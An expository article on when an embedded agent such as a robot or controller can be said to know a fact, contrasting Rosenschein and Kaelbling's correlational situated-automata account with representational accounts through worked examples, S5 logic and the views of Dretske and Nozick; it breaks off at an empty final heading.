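# When does an embedded agent know a fact? Correlational and representational accounts

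## Two answers to the question of what a machine knows

Engineers readily describe machines that steer, heat or guard things as knowing facts about their surroundings. Computer scientists have given two accounts of what such knowledge consists in. On one account it lies in what the machine stores, and on the other in how the machine's internal state varies with the world. A simple robot illustrates the difference. It rolls along corridors with a distance sensor at the front and a one-bit register inside. Its circuitry sets the register to 1 whenever something blocks the path ahead and to 0 whenever the path is clear, and the motor stops while the register holds 1. When someone leaves a box in its path, the register changes to 1 and the robot stops. Does the robot know that its path is blocked?

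There is a case for each answer. The robot stops for boxes and rolls on when there are none, and this isn't luck, because the register would have held 0 if the box had not been there. But the robot stores only one bit. It has no symbol for a path or a box, and it could not answer a question about either.

### States, situations and propositions

The robot is an *embedded agent*, a system that senses and acts on an environment it is part of. An agent's *internal state* is the set of values in its memory, registers or activations (the numbers inside a neural network) at a given moment. This robot's internal state is the one bit.

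A *possible situation* is a complete state of the agent and its environment that the assumed constraints allow. It specifies every detail, including the lighting in the corridor and the charge in the battery. If only the path and the register matter, there are four combinations, because the path is blocked or clear and the register holds 1 or 0. The assumption that the sensor and the circuit work as described rules out blocked with 0 and clear with 1.

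A *proposition*, such as "the path is blocked", is then the set of possible situations in which it is true. This approach comes from Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who worked on robot control in California in the 1980s. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), a report for the US Air Force, treats each situation as a pair of a "world" (a whole history of the system's values) and a time, so the same proposition can be true at noon and false a minute later. Logic becomes a comparison of sets. "A box blocks the path" implies "something blocks the path" because every situation in the first set is also in the second.

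Whether a 1 in the register guarantees an obstacle depends on the constraints on the robot and its environment. Suppose that low sun through a window can trip the distance sensor. The register can then hold a 1 when the path is clear, so the 1 no longer guarantees an obstacle. If the robot never leaves a windowless basement, this cannot happen and the guarantee returns, even though the circuit is unchanged. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, argue more generally that the information in a state is relative to constraints on the rest of the system, including constraints on how the agent acts. The tighter those constraints, the more a designer can deduce about the world from the same internal value.

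To say that the robot in the sunlit corridor is wrong, we need the notion of a state's *assigned meaning*. The robot's builder intended a 1 in this register to mean that the path is blocked, so that is the state's assigned meaning. A state can get its assigned meaning from its design or from how the rest of the system uses it, and it keeps that meaning whether or not the condition holds. The meaning depends on the register, since a 1 in another register might stand for a low battery. In a thin sense of *belief*, the robot believes p when it is in a state whose assigned meaning is p. When the sun trips the sensor and the path is clear, the robot falsely believes that its path is blocked.

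Knowledge must be true, so an agent cannot know that the path is blocked when it is clear, however good its evidence. A correlation between state and world ensures this, because whatever holds in every possible situation in which the agent is in a certain state also holds in the actual one. But for the same reason, a state can never be false if it means only what it correlates with. In the sunlit corridor, the 1 guarantees only that either something blocks the path or the sun is on the sensor, which is true. The error appears only when someone compares what the state guarantees with what it was designed to mean, and much of the engineering consists in making the two agree.

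### The contrast of 1985

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, presented the two accounts together and named them. He thought the prevailing theory of knowledge representation rested on a very limited idea of what it means for a machine to know something.

He called the prevailing idea the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach. On this approach, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of a formal language with a settled interpretation, or if such a sentence can be derived, by the rules of a suitable logic, from others that the state encodes. For example, a robot might store "there is an object 20 centimetres ahead" and "any object within 30 centimetres ahead blocks the path". It would know that its path is blocked even if its memory did not contain that sentence, because it follows from the two stored ones.

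Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines a machine's knowledge by how its state relates to the state of its environment over time. An automaton is a device that moves from state to state by fixed rules, and "situated" means that the analysis includes the surroundings in which it runs. Roughly, the machine knows a fact when its state *carries* that fact, meaning that the fact holds in every possible situation in which the machine is in that state. The designer still uses logic to describe the machine from outside, but the machine itself need not contain any. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, spoke of a "correlational definition of knowledge" and observed that it can satisfy S5, a standard formal logic of knowledge, without any stored formulas.

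The situated-automata approach is the main example of a *correlational account*. The interpreted-symbolic-structure approach belongs to a wider family of *representational accounts*. These all require an internal item that stands for the fact and that the agent stores, can derive, or uses to stand for the fact. The item need not be a sentence. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi 1986) describes the classical approach more loosely than Rosenschein does, as ascribing knowledge on the basis of information in data structures, which include networks of linked concepts as well as logical formulas.

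On the correlational account, the robot knows in the basement that its path is blocked, but it doesn't know this in the sunlit corridor, even when there is a box in front of it. On the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, it seems to know nothing in either place, because it stores no sentence. But one could treat the register as a tiny language with two sentences, "0" and "1", and Kaelbling and Rosenschein remark that an agent's signals can count as a system of signs whose interpretations are the conditions with which they correlate. A defender of stored sentences could answer that sentences in a real language combine and lead to one another, which a single bit does not do. Representational accounts differ on how much structure an internal item needs before it represents anything.

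The accounts can also disagree the other way round. Suppose a second robot recorded last night that the door at the end of the corridor was shut. This morning the sentence is still in its memory, and the door is still shut. The robot stores a true sentence, which is enough for knowledge on the 1985 formulation. But its state does not carry the fact, because the robot could have the same memory with the door open, for example if the caretaker had opened it at dawn.

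A machine cannot consult much of its correlational knowledge. If the 1 in the register guarantees an obstacle, it also guarantees the infinitely many logical consequences of there being an obstacle. The robot does not have to store these consequences, but it also cannot produce them on request. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge "external" and acknowledge that a component of a system cannot answer questions based on it. They defend it as a tool for designers reasoning about the system, because it captures how designers already reason. This gives a reason to use the notion, but someone who accepts the defence could still doubt that a machine with nothing to consult knows anything in the sense that people do.

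### Why speed mattered

The correlational account came out of a practical difficulty with robots. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that any intelligent system in a moderately complex or unpredictable environment must respond to changes as they happen. A robot that carries out its plan without checking whether its movements have had their intended effects may manage simple tasks in a carefully arranged workshop, but it will go wrong elsewhere.

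The standard design of the time made continuous response hard. Its designers gave the machine a stock of sentences about the world. Perception added new ones as the machine ran, inference procedures drew conclusions and revised the stock, and the machine then tried to deduce which action would serve its goals. The design was attractive because a few general rules gave the machine access to far more facts than anyone could have listed in advance, and because each sentence had a clear meaning. But a robot that moves at one metre a second and needs two seconds for a deduction travels two metres before it has the result, and the box may have been one metre away. In the 1990 report Rosenschein wrote that, where a system must interact with its environment continuously and at high speed, deriving facts from a store of premises and keeping that store consistent with the world often takes too much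 computation to be practical. *Integrating planning and reactive control*, which he and Kaelbling presented in 1989, stated that in planning, even moderately rich languages for describing goals and actions led to inefficiencies that made the approach unsuitable for realistic applications.

Control engineers already had machines that updated their internal values and responded within a fixed time, but those machines worked with numbers and offered no obvious way to handle a condition such as "the book is in room 1 or room 2". Rosenschein wanted both the fixed response time of control engineering and the clear meanings of logic. His central observation was that the symbols or numbers in the running machine matter only because they stand for definite conditions to the designer, and because the machine is built so that the condition holds whenever the value is present. If that is right, the reasoning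 can take place before the machine is switched on.

*Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata* (1994), a survey page on their work, quotes an example from Kaelbling. One input bit is on only when it is raining, and whenever it is raining the ground is wet. The designer wants an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet. A machine of the older kind would store the rule about rain as a sentence and apply it each time. In Kaelbling's example, a program applies the rule once, in advance, and produces a circuit in which the rain bit turns on the wet-ground bit, so the finished machine has no sentences to search.

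Vera and Simon disputed the premise about speed in *Situated Action*, which they wrote against a wider movement of the same name that denied that symbol processing is the right description of intelligent systems. They maintained that several existing symbolic systems coped well with tasks under time pressure in complex environments, and that the supposed counterexamples were themselves "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)". If they were right about the first point, slowness is no reason to stop using stored sentences to build robots. The correlational account of knowledge could still be correct, because a stored sentence is also an internal state, and we can ask whether it, like the register's state, would have been there if the fact had not held. The argument from speed supports only a way of building robots, so the correlational account needs separate arguments.

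### Two uses of "embedded"

Kaelbling and Rosenschein use "embedded agent" to mean a computer system that senses its environment, keeps track of complex, changing conditions and acts on the environment in goal-directed ways. They model the agent and its environment as two automata, each of which changes state in response to signals from the other. A program that takes an input, prints an answer and stops is not embedded in this sense.

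In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use "embedded" in a more demanding sense. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind, but Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, can reason about and alter herself, and has no clean boundary marking her inputs and outputs. By this standard, the two automata of 1990, which exchange signals across a definite boundary, look more like Alexei and his game.

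If knowing requires stored representations, an agent like Emmy, which is smaller than its world, can know only what it can fit in some compressed form. The correlational account refers to every possible situation, but the agent does not have to store a list of them. Whoever analyses or designs the agent has to specify those situations instead, which is difficult because the agent's own behaviour helps determine which ones can arise. In Rosenschein's construction, the designer therefore has to start from an approximate description of the world, which is not fully settled until the agent is.

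### How cautious perception should be

Both accounts leave the designer to choose what evidence the circuit should require. Suppose the builder of the corridor robot adds an ultrasonic sensor to prevent false stops in sunlight. Sunlight trips only the optical sensor, and a corner of the wall sometimes sends a false echo that trips only the ultrasonic one. If the circuit sets the register to 1 only when both sensors respond, neither sunlight nor the corner can stop the robot. But a glass door reflects sound and lets light through, so only the ultrasonic sensor responds to it, and the register stays at 0. If the circuit sets the register to 1 when either sensor responds, the robot stops for the glass door but also stops for sunlight again.

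The register's value is a *perceptual report*, an internal value that has an assigned meaning and that perception sets from sensor readings. The question is how much evidence perception should require before it reports something, since each added requirement prevents some errors but also leaves some true things unreported. Perception could avoid all errors by producing only values whose meaning is trivially true, which Rosenschein's scheme allows, but those reports would be useless.

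How bad it is to miss a truth depends partly on what a 0 in the register means. If 0 means "the path is clear", the robot in front of the glass door has a false belief, because its caution about reporting an obstacle has led it to report a clear path wrongly. If 0 means "no verdict", the robot is merely ignorant. In either case, it hits the door if its motor runs whenever the register holds 0.

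## Testing whether an agent's state carries a fact

To test whether an agent's state carries a fact, a designer lists every possible situation in which the agent would be in that state and checks whether the fact holds in all of them. A single exception, however unlikely, means that the state does not carry the fact. Kaelbling and Rosenschein write this condition as K(x, p), where x is a part of the machine that can take different values, such as a register, and p is a proposition. K(x, p) is true in a situation s if p is true in every possible situation in which x has the same value as it has in s.

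A photographer's darkroom is simple enough for the whole list to fit in a table. It has a lamp, a door onto a lit corridor, and a controller that opens a box of photographic paper when the room is dark. The controller's only internal state is a light sensor's reading, which is bright if light comes from the door or the lamp.

| Door | Lamp | Sensor reading | Is "open or on" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
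| open | on | bright | yes |
| open | off | bright | yes |
| closed | on | bright | yes |
| closed | off | dark | no |

Only one situation produces a dark reading, so dark carries "the door is closed and the lamp is off", as well as each half separately. Three situations produce a bright reading. The door is closed in one of them and the lamp is off in another, so bright carries neither "the door is open" nor "the lamp is on". It does carry "the door is open or the lamp is on", which holds in all three. Suppose the door is open and the lamp is off. The light on the sensor came through the door, but the reading still does not carry "the door is open", because the lamp alone could have produced the same reading.

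The group for a value is also the strongest proposition the value carries, and every other proposition it carries follows from it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling therefore identify the information in a value with the set of situations in which the value occurs. A situation compatible with two values must lie in both sets, so it is easy to work out what several parts carry together. Suppose the controller gains a switch bit, which is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. A bright reading occurs in three situations, and a switch bit of 0 occurs in two. The only situation in both sets is the one with the door open and the lamp off, so the pair carries "the door is open" although neither part carries it alone. Adding a part never removes information the machine already carries, so engineers can develop parts separately and then combine them.

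A circuit loses information when it gives the same output for two different inputs. The output then carries only the information that one or the other of the corresponding conditions holds. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call this a form of forgetting. The light sensor, for example, gives the same reading for three conditions of the room, so a circuit that receives only this reading cannot tell them apart.

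### Why this knowledge obeys S5

All the laws of S5 follow from the definition of K(x, p), because having the same value of x is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every situation matches itself), symmetric (if s matches t, then t matches s) and transitive (if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u). *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a textbook that Fagin, Halpern and Vardi wrote with Yoram Moses, traces each law to the properties it needs.

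- Truth: if K(x, p), then p. This needs only reflexivity, which puts the actual situation in its own group.
- Closure under implication: if K(x, p) and K(x, p implies q), then K(x, q). Both p and "p implies q" hold in every situation in the group, so q does too. This needs no property of the relation at all.
- Positive introspection: if K(x, p), then K(x, K(x, p)). Take any situation t that matches the actual one. Whatever matches t also matches the actual situation, by transitivity, so p is true there. K(x, p) therefore holds at t, and t could have been any member of the group.
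- Negative introspection: if K(x, p) is false, then K(x, not K(x, p)). If K(x, p) is false, p fails in some situation u in the group. By symmetry and transitivity every other member of the group matches u, so K(x, p) is false at each of them.

The introspection laws apply even to a machine that does not examine itself. In the darkroom, a bright reading carries the fact that it does not carry "the door is open", even though the controller has no circuit that monitors the sensor. This holds because whether a value carries p depends only on which value it is, and the value is the same throughout the group.

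S5 also has a rule that whatever is true in every possible situation is known. Every value of every part, even a screw that never changes, therefore carries all of mathematics and whatever constraints the designer has assumed. *Reasoning About Knowledge* points out that this rule and closure under implication hold whatever the relation between situations, so anyone who defines knowledge by possible situations has to accept them. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have objected to S5 as a logic of human knowledge, because people do not draw every consequence of what they know and do not always notice their own ignorance. They reply that these objections do not apply to a notion of knowledge on which the agent does no reasoning.

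### What the designer gains

Fagin and colleagues call this kind of knowledge external. The controller cannot apply the test itself, because the test requires the list of possible situations and a way to compare them, and the controller is in only one situation, with one reading.

*Reasoning About Knowledge* makes the same point about people in its discussion of a puzzle in which a father asks children whether they have mud on their own foreheads, and they must work it out from one another's answers. A child may have enough information to settle the question but not be bright enough to see that. Such a child knows the answer in the external sense, but must also compute it to reply to the father.

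External knowledge can nonetheless constrain what a machine may do. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) proposes the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that condition is also necessary for the action. Suppose the controller's action depends only on x, and it must never open the paper box unless the door is closed and the lamp is off. Suppose also that it opens the box when x has the value v. If v also occurred with the lamp on, the controller would open the box then too and spoil the paper. So v must carry "the door is closed and the lamp is off".

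The designer can derive this requirement from the specification before choosing a sensor. Moses applies the principle to systems of several agents and concludes that any plan that meets such a specification must ensure that the agents gain the knowledge and detect it. In the darkroom, a wire from the dark reading to the box's motor is enough for that.

### Which situations count as possible

All these results depend on the list, which the test cannot supply. If the designer removes the lamp from the darkroom, two rows of the table disappear and a bright reading carries "the door is open". If the sensor can break and stick at either reading, every condition of the room can occur with either value, so neither value rules out any condition of the room. A bright reading then carries at most that the door is open, the lamp is on or the sensor is broken.

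| What the designer allows | Bright carries | Dark carries |
|---|---|---|
| lamp on or off, sensor works | open or on | closed and off |
| lamp never on, sensor works | open | closed |
| lamp on or off, sensor may stick at dark | open or on | nothing about the door or lamp |
| lamp on or off, sensor may stick at either reading | nothing about the door or lamp | nothing about the door or lamp |

The third row matters for engineering because the controller opens the paper box on a dark reading. A sensor that can fail only towards dark gives trustworthy bright readings, but if it fails, the controller may open the box in the light and expose the paper. A sensor that could stick only at bright would keep the paper safe, although a broken one might keep the box shut for ever.

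Adding situations to the list can only enlarge the groups, and a larger group has fewer propositions that are true throughout it. A list that is too long therefore reduces the content the designer can attribute to the agent's state. A list that is too short is more dangerous, because the designer may attribute false content. Suppose the designer has left out situations in which the lamp is on, and a visitor walks in with a torch and shuts the door behind him. According to the list, the bright reading carries "the door is open", but the door is closed. The law of truth does not apply here, because its proof assumes that the actual situation belongs to its own group, and this situation is not on the list.

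*Reasoning About Knowledge* makes a similar omission openly. In its example, a man walking through San Francisco on a sunny day knows that it is sunny because it is sunny in every world he considers possible. The book adds in parentheses that this assumes he does not consider it possible that he is hallucinating and it is raining.

Requiring the list to include the actual situation is not enough. A designer could list the actual situation and nothing else, and then every state would carry every truth. The test also needs a rule for which alternatives the list must include. Rosenschein and Kaelbling keep the histories that are consistent with the "intended constraints", and they mention laws of nature and fixed rules of operation as sources. This excludes a list made up for the occasion, but it leaves a great deal to the designer. For example, the designer must decide whether to rule out someone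 bringing a torch into a darkroom, which no law of nature prevents but a house rule might, if people obey it.

### What the agent does changes what its state carries

An agent's own program is one of these constraints. Suppose only the controller can light the lamp. If its program never does so, situations with the lamp on cannot arise, and a bright reading carries "the door is open". If a programmer later adds a routine that lights the lamp every evening for the cleaner, a bright reading no longer carries that content, even though the sensor is unchanged. Any part of the program that relied on it is then wrong.

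Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe two ways of coping with this. The designer can refine perception and action together, so that the account of what each value carries becomes more specific as the agent's behaviour does. Or the designer can develop perception separately, agreeing with the designer of the action part only on the data structures the two parts share. Kaelbling and Rosenschein grant that a designer may occasionally have to rely on a fact about what the agent will do, but they expect the work to be considerably simpler where such cases can be kept few or ignored. In the darkroom, the controller could store its last command to the lamp as the switch bit. A bright reading together with the command "off" then carries "the door is open" under either program, provided the lamp responds correctly to commands.

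Memory also has a less obvious effect on what agents can know, which Fagin and colleagues showed with an example about two agents, Alice and Bob. Suppose the only fact of interest about the environment is whether it is raining in San Francisco. Alice does not know whether it is raining, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob does not know that it is dry. S5 permits this combination, but Fagin and Vardi had earlier proved that it cannot arise among robots that observe the weather, exchange honest messages and never forget anything.

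The informal argument assumes that Alice does not know that it is raining and derives a contradiction. Suppose it is dry. Then neither Alice nor Bob knows that it is dry. Bob could send Alice the message "I don't know that it is raining". Alice could then rule out rain, because she knows that Bob would know if it were raining. They would have discovered that it is dry just by talking, without any prior evidence of it, which is impossible. So it must be raining. The same argument applies in every situation that Alice's information allows, so Alice knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption.

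Fagin and colleagues then give a simple example of this supposedly unattainable combination. Let p be "the communication line between Alice and Bob is up". Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is up, but Alice doesn't, since she cannot tell whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line is down, Bob is unaware of it, because for all he can tell she never sent anything. The argument about the weather fails here because it relies on Bob sending Alice a message when p is false, and no message can reach her when the line is down.

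The argument still fails if Bob has a separate, reliable line back to Alice. Let p now be only the claim that the line from Alice to Bob is up. Bob's message would get through, but the arrival of "Hello" has given the pair information that they did not have between them before. The argument assumed that talking could not add to their combined information, which is false when the environment affects whether messages arrive.

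Forgetting produces the combination even when p is about the weather. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets rain but may forget that it is dry. It is raining and Bob knows it. He tells her "either I know that it is raining or I know that it is dry", and then "I don't know that it is dry". Alice cannot tell whether it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and he forgot between the two messages. An agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so a machine with a fixed number of states is a standard example of an agent that forgets.

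The general result depends on three assumptions: the agents never forget, their initial states come from separate observations of the environment, and the environment does not affect how their states change afterwards. Under these assumptions, knowledge satisfies a law that S5 does not contain. If the agents' pooled information rules out some complete state of the environment, then at least one agent already rules it out alone. If any one of the assumptions fails while the other two hold, every combination that S5 permits can occur in some system, so the extra law is no longer guaranteed.

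The darkroom shows that this law is limited to complete states of the environment. We can treat the light sensor and the switch bit as two agents. When the sensor reads bright and the switch bit is 0, together they rule out every situation in which the door is closed. The sensor alone rules out "closed and off" and the switch bit alone rules out "closed and on", as the law requires. But neither alone rules out "closed", which is not a complete state because it doesn't specify whether the lamp is on.

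The law excludes Alice's predicament for a similar reason. Suppose she were in it when it was dry. Neither her state nor Bob's would rule out rain, so by the law their pooled states would not rule it out either. It could then rain while both were in exactly these states. In that case Bob would know it was raining, because Alice's state guarantees that he knows whenever it rains. But his state also occurs in dry weather, so he would not know, which is a contradiction.

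An embedded agent with a small memory, whose surroundings can interfere with its sensors and messages, will usually violate at least two of the three assumptions, so a designer should not count on the extra law for it. The theorem covers only environments that stay the same throughout a run, so it suits sensors reporting on a single moment better than a robot that changes its surroundings.

### Dretske's lawful connections

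In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske had already faced the problem of which alternatives to admit. He analysed knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines this information in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given only what the receiver already knows. In Dretske's example, a petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if its reading makes that certain.

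Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry F at 0.91 and G at 0.91 without carrying "F and G", whose probability would be only about 0.83 if the two were independent. Second, a chain of signals could lose the message even though each link met the 0.9 threshold. Third, any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that a ball is red just because it came from that bag. K(x, p) avoids the first two problems because what holds without exception in a group can be combined and passed along without loss. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought that requiring certainty was a mistake, but not one that ruined Dretske's general plan.

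If there are finitely many situations, each with a nonzero probability, a fact is certain given the signal exactly when it is true in every situation in the group. The main difference is Dretske's clause about what the receiver already knows. On his definition, a signal cannot inform anyone of something that was already certain, whereas K(x, p) holds for every such truth. Kaelbling and Rosenschein have no separate term for background knowledge, but the switch bit serves the same purpose. If the memory carries "the lamp is off", then the memory and a bright reading together carry "the door is open".

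Dretske also requires the connection between signal and fact to be lawful, which limits the alternatives a designer can take off the list. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room but not of his reader's, even when both rooms are at 72°F, because it would not read 72 unless his own room were at that temperature, but it could read 72 whatever the temperature of the other room. The designer must therefore keep the situations in which the two rooms differ, even if they never have differed, unless a law or a dependable mechanism rules them out.

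This standard could be too strict. No instrument excludes every failure that someone can imagine, and Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, quotes Dretske conceding that no signal can eliminate the possibility that a deceptive demon or a freak cosmic accident produced it. Dretske's answer relies on channel conditions, which are conditions that the signal depends on but whose failure is not an open alternative in the circumstances. The soundness of a sensor that cannot in fact have broken is one example. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates his definition into a modal logic, in the same family as S5, and uses it to explain channel conditions and relevant alternatives. In the darkroom example, if the sensor's soundness is a channel condition, situations with a broken sensor do not go on the list.

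By K(x, p), a bright reading trivially carries "the sensor works", because the sensor works in every situation on the list. This gives the designer no evidence that the sensor works, since the designer assumed it in drawing up the list. Dretske denies that a person who knows something must also know that she knows it, or have received the further information that her signal was genuine. Positive introspection gives K(x, K(x, p)), but this does not supply that further information, because it presupposes the same list as K(x, p).

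The reading does not carry the information that the sensor works, on Dretske's definition, if that was already certain. This bears on his view, held since about 1970, that knowledge is not closed under known implication. He thinks a person can see that there are cookies in the jar but cannot see that there is an external world, although the first implies the second. Jäger argues that Dretske's definition of information rules this out. Suppose a signal makes it certain that an animal is a zebra. Being a zebra implies not being a painted mule, so the signal also makes it certain that the animal is not a painted mule. The signal fails to carry this information only if it was already certain, and Jäger maintains that Dretske cannot say it was, because Dretske grants the sceptic that nobody is entitled to be certain of such things.

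The last step is the weak one. Dretske's probabilities describe objective connections between signals and their sources. Even if a person cannot establish that the animal is not a painted mule, there may have been no objective chance that it was one. If there was none, the second clause of the definition fails for "not a painted mule", and so closure fails too, as Dretske wanted. But this defence works only where the channel conditions hold, and the receiver may be unable to check whether they do.

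### Nozick's nearest situations

Robert Nozick also gave up closure, but with a different account of knowledge. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he proposed that a person knows p if p is true, the person believes p, would not believe p if p were false, and would still believe p if p were true in slightly different circumstances. Such a belief *tracks* the fact. The third condition resembles the correlational test, since K(x, p) requires x to have some other value in every possible situation in which p is false, but Nozick considers only the situations of this kind that are most like the actual one. His fourth condition has no counterpart in K(x, p), which allows a state to carry a fact even if the fact often holds without the state.

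Suppose the lamp in the darkroom works but nobody has turned it on for years. The door is open, the sensor reads bright, and the designer has assigned this reading the meaning "the door is open". If the door were closed, the lamp would still be off and the sensor would read dark. If the door were open in slightly different circumstances, the sensor would still read bright. The controller therefore meets Nozick's conditions for knowing that the door is open, but it fails the correlational test because the sensor could also read bright with the door closed and the lamp on.

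Now let q be "it is not the case that the door is closed and the lamp is on". Since q must be true if the door is open, suppose the designer lets the bright reading stand for q as well. If q were false, the door would be closed and the lamp on, and the sensor would still read bright. The controller would still believe q, so it does not know q, although it knows that the door is open, which implies q. Nozick accepted this kind of result and used it against scepticism. On his account, someone can know that he has hands without knowing that he is not a brain in a vat.

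Closure fails because Nozick's test considers different situations for each proposition. Checking "the door is open" means imagining the door closed with the lamp still off, while checking q means imagining the lamp on. The correlational test uses the same group of situations for every proposition, so if "the door is open" is true throughout the group, anything it implies is too. The bright reading carries neither proposition if the list includes the lamp, and both if it doesn't.

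For a designer this is a strong reason to prefer the correlational test. A program that works out in advance what each register carries does so by inferring it from what other registers carry, and those inferences are reliable only if closure holds. Under Nozick's test, the controller can still have knowledge despite a remote possibility, such as the lighting of a lamp that nobody lights. But the test replaces the choice of a list with a judgement about which situations are most like the actual one, and a designer cannot tell from a circuit diagram how many years a lamp must go unlit before its being on counts as remote.

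## Building a machine whose states track facts

The correlational test is applied to a finished machine to work out which facts its states carry. A designer usually starts with the facts the machine should track and needs a circuit whose states will carry them. Rosenschein worked out a method for this in a 1989 paper, which he and Kaelbling included as an appendix to their Air Force report. The designer describes how the world changes, what the inputs mean, and what each internal value should mean. The machine's starting value and the rule for updating it then follow mathematically.

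### Values, meanings and representations

Suppose a small car park has one barrier and a register that controls the lights inside. The register can hold three values. "Empty" means no car is inside, and "occupied" means at least one car is inside. "Unknown" has a trivial meaning that is true in every situation.

Rosenschein describes such a register with an *informational data type*, written (D, M, R). D is the set of values, here the three just listed. M maps each value to its assigned meaning. R maps a condition p to R(p), the value the register should take to represent p.

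M and R must be chosen so that p implies M(R(p)). If p is "exactly three cars are inside", R(p) can be "occupied", because three cars imply at least one, but it cannot be "empty". "Unknown" would also satisfy the requirement, but it would leave out information the register could express, so Rosenschein generally assumes that R picks a value whose meaning is as specific as p allows.

Representing a condition can lose information because the implication holds in only one direction. If three cars are inside, then at least one is, but the number three cannot be recovered from "occupied". The condition "fewer than ten cars are inside" loses all its information, since "unknown" is the only value whose meaning follows from it. D must always contain a value with a trivial meaning, or R would have nothing to assign to such conditions. A larger register loses less information. Eight bits give 256 values,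 enough for "unknown" and every count from 0 to 200.

### The update rule

The designer also needs a description of the world, which has two parts. One is a proposition p0 that is true when the machine starts. The other is a function S that takes any proposition to the strongest proposition that must hold one tick of the machine's clock later. If u is the current input, v is the register's current value and M_in gives the meanings of the inputs, the machine is:

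- starting value = R(p0)
- next value = R(S(M_in(u) and M(v)))

The second line has three steps: combining the meanings of the input and the old value, working out what must then be true one tick later, and representing the result in the register.

In the car park, the barrier's sensor tells the register whether a car is driving in, a car is driving out, or the barrier is quiet. Cars pass one at a time and take one tick to do so. The rule then gives this table of next values:

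| Old value | Car driving in | Car driving out | Barrier quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | occupied | cannot happen | empty |
| occupied | occupied | unknown | occupied |
| unknown | occupied | unknown | unknown |

Suppose three cars are inside and one drives out. Two are left, but the register changes from "occupied" to "unknown". "Occupied" meant only that at least one car was inside, so after one leaves there may be none. The register never stored the number of cars, and later steps have only the register to work from. A register that counted cars would not have this problem.

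One cell is marked "cannot happen" because a car that is leaving is still inside, so the car park is not empty. The rule permits any value in that cell, since a contradiction implies the meaning of every value. A careful designer would use "unknown", in case the sensor has missed a car.

### Why the state stays true to its meaning

Rosenschein proves by induction on time that, in every possible history and at every tick, the assigned meaning of the register's value is true.

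At the start, p0 is true and the register holds R(p0). Since p0 implies M(R(p0)), the meaning of the starting value is true.

Suppose that at tick t the register holds v and M(v) is true. The input u is truthful, so M_in(u) is also true. By the definition of S, the proposition S(M_in(u) and M(v)) is then true at tick t + 1. The register's new value represents that proposition, and any proposition implies the meaning of its representation. So the meaning of the new value is true at t + 1, and the same argument applies to the next tick.

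Therefore, in every possible situation where the register holds a given value, the meaning assigned to that value is true. The register thus carries that meaning, in the sense of K(x, p), without containing any sentence about cars.

The proof has two substantial premises, that the inputs are truthful and that the description of the world is correct. The description can be vague and still be correct. If the designer suspects that staff sometimes let a car in through a back gate, she can weaken S so that "empty" with a quiet barrier leads only to "unknown". The register will be less useful, but its values will still be true. If there is a back gate and she leaves it out, the register may hold "empty" while someone is parking. The circuit must also compute the rule it was designed to compute, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

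Each step of the induction relies on the one before, so a single false input can leave the register wrong for many ticks. If the sensor misses a car driving into an empty car park, the register goes on holding "empty" until something happens at the barrier. Memory lets a machine track what it can no longer sense, but it also preserves mistakes. The corridor robot's register had no memory, so it was right again as soon as its sensor was.

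### A lower bound on Fred's age

Rosenschein's own example is a location (any part of the machine that can hold a value) that records Fred's age. Each value is a pair of a bit, called the *valid bit*, and a whole number. When the bit is 1, the number is a lower bound on Fred's age, so [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14. When the bit is 0, as in [0, 14], the whole value has a trivial meaning, whatever the number.

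This data type cannot record that Fred is exactly 30. The best available value is [1, 30]. If the machine's only information is that Fred is either 12 or 40, the value should be [1, 12]. The data type has no useful value for "Fred is under 21".

The designer must also specify how to combine two values, because the machine may get information about Fred from several places. If both valid bits are 1, the combined value keeps the larger number, since someone who is at least 14 and at least 17 is at least 17. If only one valid bit is 1, the combined value keeps the number that goes with it. The combined valid bit is 1 if either original bit was 1. So [1, 14] and [1, 17] give [1, 17], while [1, 14] and [0, 99] give [1, 14].

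Combining loses no information here, but that depends on the data type. Suppose the location had an extra bit to show whether its number was a lower or an upper bound. It could not hold both "at least 14" and "at most 20", and neither is more specific than the other. M does not determine which to keep, so Rosenschein has the designer supply the combining rule.

The designer can add the fact that people can vote from the age of 18. The compiler (the program that turns the designer's description into a circuit) can use this fact to set a second location, a single bit meaning "Fred can vote", which should be 1 when the valid bit is 1 and the number is at least 18. This takes a comparison and an AND gate, and the finished machine does not store the rule about voting. Rosenschein calls such a step a translation. It takes the meaning of a value in the first location and represents it in the data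 type of the second. The voting bit is 0 for [1, 17], but this does not mean that Fred cannot vote, because he may be 40 without anything in the machine's inputs showing it.

A lower bound on age is also easy to keep true, since nobody gets younger. If the machine keeps [1, 17] for ten years, the value stays true, though it becomes less informative than it could be. An upper bound would become false at some birthday unless the machine raised it in time, so the machine's update rule would need a clock.

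### How the parts add up

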